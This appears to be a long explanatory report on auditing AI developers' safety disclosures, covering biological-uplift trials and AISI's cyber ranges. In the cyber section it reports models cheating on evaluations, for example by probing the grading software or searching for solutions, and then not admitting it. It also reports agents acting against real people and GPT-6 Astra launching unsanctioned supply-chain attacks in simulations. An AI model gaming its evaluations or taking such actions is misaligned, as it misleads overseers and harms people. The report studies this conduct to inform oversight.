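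Three cards are a small sample, and all three authors had helped to write STREAM. They also picked companies already among the most open, so a wider sample would probably have scored worse. But they thought that reports were becoming more detailed.

They were studying reports that companies published voluntarily. SB 53 has since made some reporting compulsory, but it requires very little of what is on STREAM's list. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites that bill's testing disclosures as an example of what the drafters of SB 53 removed. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed the level of detail in companies' safety frameworks among the choices California had to make in implementing SB 53.

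Companies promise different amounts of disclosure in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitments to share test results. Anthropic scored highest at 77%, ahead of OpenAI and Microsoft at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%. The lowest score was 0%. These scores measure only commitments, and a company can publish more or less than it promised. For instance, Google DeepMind had made no commitment to publish its evaluation results, but Google reported results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

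Broader rankings are less useful to an auditor because their grades don't show whether a particular result is credible. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the index covers much besides safety tests, and companies that put more work into their submissions scored considerably higher. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes a scorecard that gives safety evaluation 25% of the marks and risk mitigations only 4%, so a company could say almost nothing about its filters and still do well. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on six aspects of safety, and Anthropic came first with a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

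### A weak passage and a strong one

OpenAI published both of the following passages in 2026. The weak one is in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, which describes a biology research model that OpenAI trained from its general model GPT-5.5 and offers only to approved organisations. OpenAI writes that "outside the biological domain, its capabilities are comparable to GPT-5.5" and that it has therefore not provided results for those capabilities. On its face, this omission includes cybersecurity.

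The claim is plausible, since the extra training concerned biology. A reader can look up what OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's own card, but can't tell what "comparable" means. It could mean that OpenAI ran the same cyber tests on both models and got similar scores, or that it ran none and inferred the answer from the training. OpenAI could have made this clear with little effort by reporting two or three scores for both models.

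OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 has a strong passage on how often the model produces content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI explains that the test conversations represent difficult examples from real use, and that it built the set around cases its existing models handled badly. An answer passes if it does not break the relevant policy. OpenAI also cautions that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". A reader can therefore tell what the score measures, why it may look poor, and that a 10% error rate would not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. The reader can also look up the policy and decide whether it forbids the right things.

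An evaluation report is easier to check if it states how many requests were tested and how many times each was repeated. Anthropic gave both numbers for its test of cyber refusals without outer filters, which used 61 requests and ran each one ten times. The repetition made the result for each request more reliable but did not widen the range of requests, so the 7.5-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 deserves some caution.

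Outside testers can supply similar detail about capability. In its report on two pre-release versions of a model, SecureBio said it ran the more recent one on four question-and-answer benchmarks at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, and it explained the answer formats. With that information, a reader can ask the developer whether it released the version SecureBio tested.

### What secrecy protects

Ideally, a report would give the result for every question. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of 257 papers, recommends this because a bare score can hide scoring choices, development budgets and failures on individual examples. But a list of passes and failures is of little use without the questions, and in a test about weapons the questions may themselves be dangerous. They can reveal which steps of a project specialists consider difficult, and a good model answer would be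 more dangerous still. Specialists call this an information hazard. They use the term attention hazard when publicity alone alerts people to a method they had not considered.

Publishing a test's questions can also make later scores unreliable, because developers train models on text from the internet and a new model may have seen the answers. To avoid this, the testing company Gray Swan publishes scores and methods for each model in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the questions private. Outsiders can compare dozens of models on the same test, but they have to rely on Gray Swan's judgement that the questions are good.

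Claims of commercial secrecy are harder to assess from outside. A company may have spent heavily on a private benchmark, or on techniques for getting more out of its model, that a rival could use. But it could also invoke trade secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and a reader who sees only that something was omitted cannot tell which reason applies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes who should see which parts of this information. It reflects the thinking of member companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies would publish an outline of their methods, the background of human participants, a redacted sample question, the main findings and the study's limitations. Government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers would also see full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results.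 Only the developer and the few bodies that need them would see private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model.

Much of this, including the sample question, agrees with STREAM, but the two differ over elicitation. STREAM calls for a public list of the methods used, while the Forum would share them only within trusted networks. The Forum concedes that many experts wanted the methods public, and suggests that companies could at least publish the hours spent on elicitation. STREAM has the better case, at least for a list in general terms, because readers cannot interpret a low score unless they know how hard the testers tried.

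The Forum also lets the amount of disclosure depend on the result. Some of the experts it consulted argued for more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because the details are then less likely to help anyone cause harm and outsiders have more reason to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the company might publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but the public then learns the least about the models whose safety depends entirely on their safeguards.

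### A summary for the public, the full version for the regulator

The usual answer is to produce two versions of a report. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office gets a detailed report and everyone else gets at most a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that, for models used only in-house, developers could similarly publish redacted versions of the confidential risk summaries they already have to prepare for state officials. When a model is released publicly, however, Californians get a summary under SB 53, and no regulator reads the full report.

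Where no regulator holds the full report, STREAM offers another way to check details that a company withholds. The company can still earn credit for a sensitive detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints a statement from that body in its report. The statement should address the specific point, for example that the testers' elicitation followed good practice, rather than endorse the company in general.

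*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) is stricter about what readers should conclude, and grades the quality of a document separately from confidence in its evidence. A company that explains what it redacted and why can earn partial credit for the document, but confidence stays low if the claim rests mainly on material that readers can't see.

When the public sees only a summary and the regulator sees the full report, the public has to trust that the two match and that nothing withheld would change the conclusion. It also has to trust that someone at the regulator has the time and scientific training to read the full report properly, and would speak up about a problem. Outside evaluators could reduce this uncertainty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions and publish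 detailed reports at least quarterly.

Such statements are much less useful if the company can suppress them. None of the 12 companies in the 2025 study of safety frameworks had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Even so, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information for its Frontier Risk Report, and METR could publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. But a company that has made no commitment can refuse those terms for the next report.

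How much these requirements matter depends partly on how likely companies are to mislead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that reports are hard to verify but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in them. McCaslin and colleagues are less confident. They cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market, and Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests. These cases don't show that AI companies behave the same way, but the Volkswagen case shows a limit of any system that relies on documents, because a regulator with all the test results would still have had the wrong numbers.

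## Tests of biological capability

Testers cannot directly test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, because that would require building one, so they use substitutes. Written questions are the cheapest, because a program can mark the answers in minutes. Planning exercises cost more because specialists have to judge the plans. Trials that compare people working with and without a model cost the most, especially when the work takes place in a laboratory. The more expensive tests are closer to a real attempt but produce far fewer results.

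### Written questions

The best-known written test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which o3 at first seemed no better than o1. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, published when the first results came out in April 2025, explained that each question describes a failed experiment and asks for the most likely problem. The test's designers wanted questions that a web search would not answer, including some that depend on reading an image or on know-how that lab workers learn from colleagues. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while o3 scored 43.8%. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI models in science, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, even though they could use the internet.

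The score measures how often a model finds the right diagnosis when an expert has written the description. It does not show that the model could coach an amateur through the same work, because an amateur may not notice that the experiment has gone wrong, may describe it badly, or may lack the manual skill to fix it. The human score is also an odd basis for comparison. A virologist who gets 22% may run a productive laboratory, so the test must leave out much of what makes her good at her job. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, notes that the test also excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore covers skills related to weapons work rather than the work itself.

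An auditor should ask which version of the test a developer ran. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full test, while other sources count 322, and it reports results only for the 107 questions that need no image. A model could do well on those and still be unable to tell healthy cells from dying ones in a photograph, a distinction a beginner would often need to ask about.

Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable once it reaches 22.1%, the experts' score. Its models passed that mark long ago, and its September card reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. The mark no longer distinguishes between leading models, and small differences above it mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%, reversing their order although neither model had changed.

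Testing a model alone also leaves out its user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This measures uplift directly, but only for computer-based tasks.

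The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on the VCT, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% by themselves. The novices may have used weaker models, but the size of the gap suggests that beginners fail to get many of the correct answers a model can produce. Novices could do better as they get used to the tools, even if the models' own scores don't improve.

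### Plans that experts grade

Written plans come closer to what an attacker would need. In one kind of test, the model works alone on a long virology task, and the grader compares its answer with a list of required steps. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. In June 2026, Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one such task and 0.77 on another, where an earlier model had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned points, not to lower ability. This explanation is sensible, and it led Anthropic to discount a reassuring score. An auditor would still want to check that Anthropic isn't quicker to discount alarming scores.

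Another automated test asks whether a model can design DNA that would pass the checks suppliers run on orders. By September, Anthropic doubted that the results show whether the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test. The June card defined the test's "high concern" level as success with at least one of ten pathogens, while the September card required success with all ten. The change may only correct the wording, but an auditor should ask who made it and whether they had already seen the new model's results.

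Human graders can consider things that a fixed list misses. Specialists developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

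The three chemists were so far apart that their average is not meaningful. MCNAIR's reviewers, who agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, thought that fewer than ten experts in total might have taken part. They wanted more experts and an outside assessment of the evidence that Anthropic keeps private.

Even a good panel can judge only whether a plan looks workable. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it could not test the biological designs Mythos 5 had produced. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, describes a series of physical steps that follow the planning, each needing its own equipment and practical skill. If there were seven steps in a series, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing them all would be less than 1%. Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps would leave the overall odds extremely low.

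By the same arithmetic, modest help at every step could add up. If a model raised the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of finishing would rise from 0.8% to 8%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and an attacker can repeat a failed one. But the chance of finishing depends greatly on whether a model helps a lot with one step or a little with all of them, and a plan's grade does not show which.

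### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether LLMs help novices do physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

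The participants faced five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

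The main measure, which the team registered before the trial started, was how many people would complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

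Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is also consistent with no effect or a lower chance of success. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it should carry less weight than the measure they had registered.

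Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. The groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### What the trial could have detected

The finding that models made no significant difference means little without knowing how large a difference the trial could have detected. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core sequence, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that gap. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, so the trial had much less power (the chance of detecting a real effect) than planned.

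The internet group had five successes. Under the test the team used, the model group would have needed 13, or 17%, for the difference to count as significant. Even ten successes, twice the internet group's total, would not have been enough.

A trial can also miss a real effect by chance, so the true effect must be even larger for the trial to be likely to detect it. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Researchers usually want at least 80%. By a rough calculation using the team's own test, the trial had an 80% chance only if models raised the true completion rate to about 20 to 22%, slightly more than three times the rate without them.

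The result is therefore good evidence against very large effects. If the fourfold gain that Zhang measured at the computer had carried over to the core sequence, the trial would have had a more than 90% chance of detecting it. The confidence interval for the core sequence also excludes a gain that large, since it runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.62 times that rate.

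But the trial was too small to rule out that models help novices. It would probably not have detected a doubling of the completion rate, which many people would call serious help. Anthropic's CB-1 definition refers to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic training, without giving a number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from this base rate, a regulator would need more than 500 participants, over three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

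The trial may also either overstate or understate the danger. The participants' work was easier than a real attempt because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But an attacker could work more than four hours a day and use newer models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

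How long the finding will hold depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked the manual skills for laboratory work, which no chatbot can supply, better models would change little. But SecureBio and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues also found that models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials in the DNA task. Developers can reduce such errors, so a newer model might help novices much more even if their manual skills were no better.

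Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial using 2026 models. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab could run one. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

### Developers' own trials

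Developers' studies with people use newer models, but they are much smaller, and participants produce a document instead of a laboratory result. *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which the control group's average score was 0.27 and the best-equipped group's was 0.68. Plans written with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with an older model. The model clearly improved the plans, but plans with that many critical failures would presumably not work as written.

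For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a biological trial with five teams of three and a chemical trial in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The biology teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but stress-testing found critical gaps in every plan. Such self-reports need checking, because in the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over time that models would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced.

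Anthropic got its strongest sign of CB-2 ability from a harmless exercise. Teams with access to Mythos 5 had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against an engineered disease. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had only a general biologist. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

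Six teams are very few for such a conclusion. If all six had been equally good, general teams would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three general ones, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both results fit the idea that the model largely makes up for a lack of specialist knowledge, but neither is strong evidence for it. The comparison with unaided work rests on the opinion of expert graders, who estimated in June that the teams' output would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

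Anthropic's September card lists uplift trials among its methods and refers to them in its conclusions, but it gives no results from one for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it may skip such trials for a model that does not advance the frontier. An auditor should ask whether the conclusions rely on trials of an earlier model.

### Ruling a threshold out, failing to, and acting as if it were crossed

A developer can take one of three positions on a threshold, and each calls for a different audit.

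Ruling out a threshold is the most demanding judgement because the developer claims that the model lacks an ability. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5 but called the judgement much less clear than for previous models. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but it also found that the model lacked original ideas and tended to carry out plans in which it had noticed flaws. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test scores because, in its experience, AI performs worse in real work than in well-defined tests.

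These are reasonable arguments, but they leave a lot of room for judgement. An auditor should first ask for a list, written before the tests, of results that would have reversed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues found no such list in any of the three cards they scored. The auditor could then read the experts' original notes and repeat some sessions with experts whom the company did not choose.

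The auditor should also find out whether the weaknesses that kept the model below the threshold are easy to fix. Anthropic says that better prompts and software partly fix them in Mythos 5.1, but that the lack of ideas remains. It also suspects that these weaknesses are worse in the refusal-free version its experts used than in the finished model, and says that this modestly lowers its confidence. An auditor could repeat the key sessions on the finished model. The findings would also matter for Opus 5.5, because Anthropic judged it by comparison with Mythos 5.1.

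In the second position, the developer investigates and cannot reach a conclusion. In 2025, after uplift trials, expert red teaming and written tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require stricter protections, known as ASL-3, under its policy at the time. It released the model with those protections. An auditor does not have to settle whether the model gave that much help, but can usefully check whether the protections were working on the day of release, whether they covered every product that used the model, and what evidence would later allow the company to remove them.

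A developer can also treat a model as having crossed the threshold without trying to determine whether it has. Anthropic does this for CB-1. In its June card, Anthropic said it would classify Mythos 5 this way unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. The auditor can then spend most of the time on the safeguards.

This saves effort, but it also removes the reason to keep measuring. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching safeguards are in place. But filters that are good enough for a model that saves an amateur a few weeks may be too weak for one that makes the amateur likely to succeed. An auditor should ask how much uplift the company assumed when it designed the safeguards, and when it last checked that assumption.

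### Precaution and proof

Critics object that companies are restricting their models because of tests that are no longer very informative. Models now beat the experts' score on the VCT by a wide margin, and the only large laboratory trial found that using models had no significant effect on completing the work. Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory. In February 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted that the evidence for the most serious warnings is limited, partly because there has been no AI-enabled biological attack to study.

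Defenders of the restrictions reply that precautions can be justified without proof of danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if many malicious people get easy access to a way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it. If he is right, a company that waits for conclusive evidence may not get it until an attack happens. The trial gives this argument some support because it could not rule out a doubling of the completion rate.

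The reply is a good reason to install safeguards when the evidence is unclear, but safeguards also have drawbacks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. Constantin reported that Anthropic later cut those blocks sharply. A regulator that accepts precaution should still ask a developer what result would justify loosening a safeguard. Otherwise, the regulator can't tell whether the developer loosened it carefully or because customers demanded it.

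A developer that says its model is below a threshold cannot rely on precaution either, because that is a capability claim and needs evidence. A low score on a written test such as the VCT used to provide some evidence, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to guide a user well. Leading models now score well above the experts, so the VCT can no longer provide this reassurance. Anthropic considers its automated evaluations necessary but not sufficient for judging models as capable as Mythos 5.1, so the decision depends heavily on a few experts' impressions.

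Anthropic restricts advanced biology on Fable 5 and 5.1 in case it is wrong about CB-2. This protects against ordinary users but does much less against someone who steals the model. In June, Anthropic estimated that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have "a significant chance" of reaching the biological capabilities of Mythos 5 without safeguards. The filters would be irrelevant against such an attacker, and the danger would depend on what the model can do.

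## Tests of cyber capability

Cyber claims are easier to audit than biological ones, because testers can carry out a real attack on a copy of a program on their own computers. In many tests, the evaluator hides a "flag" (a string of letters and numbers) where only a successful attacker could read it, and a script checks whether the model has found the flag. An auditor who doubts the result can run the attack again on a fresh copy of the target, without convening a panel of experts.

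The simplest tests are isolated hacking puzzles that each need only a few skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, moving from one computer to the next. Other tests have the model look for flaws in real software, possibly including "zero-days", which the software's makers don't yet know about.

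Puzzles are quick to run, but the best models now solve most of them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Digital Watch reported that a later AISI comparison gave Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. That 2.8-point lead is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, because Mythos Preview's own two scores differ by 4.4 points, though they may come from different sets of puzzles.

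### Checking how a model succeeded

A model that captures the flag in a cyber test may have done so by a route the testers had forbidden. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software. According to The Decoder, the rate of attempts ranged from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reads transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the capability results it publishes. Testers can't rely on asking the model instead, because models did not reliably admit what they had done.

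A model's memory of its training data can also inflate its score. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it broke in using a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

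Some benchmarks use another AI model to judge whether an attack exploited the intended flaw. This reintroduces some of the judgement that automatic scoring was meant to remove, so an auditor needs the transcripts as well as the scores. Cheating and memorised solutions make a model look more dangerous than it is, but a regulator checking a safety claim has more reason to worry about errors that make a model look safer than it is.

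### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later received a newer Mythos Preview checkpoint (a version saved later in development). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

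It is tempting to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good, but ten attempts say little about a success rate. One standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval from a small sample is Wilson's formula. With success rate p, n attempts and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, this gives (0.300 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives (0.600 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The other intervals in the table use the same formula. The table also includes Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, and Zero Energy, its newest range.

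| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

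The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 31% to 60%, so both could have the same true success rate. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) also gives little evidence of one. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. The improvement is still probably real, because the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one failed to finish.

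Evaluators can publish such intervals themselves. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) included 95% intervals for its ExploitBench scores. The assessment was a joint British and American test of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

A regulator often doesn't need a precise success rate, because one success without cheating shows that the model can do the task, and an attacker can try again after a failure. On a defended network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could then block the next one.

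### Budget, tools and version

A score also depends on how much computing the testers allow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its two original ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount to the score, and the researchers saw no plateau. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt on The Last Ones and expects it would have done better with more.

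AISI caps token use on its puzzles at 2.5 million when comparing models over time. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles on every attempt but sometimes failed the sixth. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. A developer reporting only the capped result could truthfully say that its model sometimes failed a long expert task, even though the model would have succeeded every time for an attacker who paid for more tokens.

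AISI also ran these puzzles with simple supporting software and acknowledges that better software would raise the scores. A model's ranking can also depend on the kind of test. AISI found that one open-weight model performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on puzzles but only like the older Opus 4.5 on ranges.

A claim such as "the model cannot take over a company network" therefore means little without the version, tools and budget that the STREAM checklist would require, and an auditor should ask whether a serious attacker could afford more. The answer may also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but AISI could not measure by how much because the models solved nearly all of its longest puzzles. The estimate is also weak because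 AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its puzzles and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones was an easy target, with deliberately placed weaknesses and no one defending it. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. One GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

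The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for corporate work, management and research, and software that automatically monitors for attacks. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, a regulator could pay for 42 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra for about $7,000, far less than a laboratory trial with hundreds of novices would cost. Building the range is harder than paying for the runs. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI needed five months to build it, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

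AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' skill, which might improve with better tools, a larger budget or a human guide. But the results could overstate the danger to a real company. No security team was watching the network, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the design, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

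The absence of defenders matters because a range without them doesn't test a model's ability to avoid detection, which may be what these models do worst. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model an average success rate of 100% on tasks in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored only 52% on evasion, which was also the skill that improved least, as GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%.

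AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. Earlier in the year, it had paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people, and by 1 October it had resumed most testing under tighter controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but removes a tool that a real attacker would have.

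On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks go through software that other people depend on. AISI was studying the model's own conduct, so the finding is weak evidence of how much Astra would help a criminal who asked.

### How OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels under its Preparedness Framework, and the two that matter for cyber are High and Critical. OpenAI describes a High model as one that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems from a distance, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

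- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

High therefore covers help to a human attacker, while both ways of reaching Critical concern what the model can do without a person guiding it. This difference could matter in California because SB 53's cyber provision, read narrowly, covers only attacks that a model carries out without human oversight.

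OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It spent the following weeks running further tests and strengthening safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold, and it released the model two days later.

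OpenAI's most important evidence came from attacks on real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra worked with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

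Irregular's results were more mixed. On FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

### What would confirm or dispute the placing

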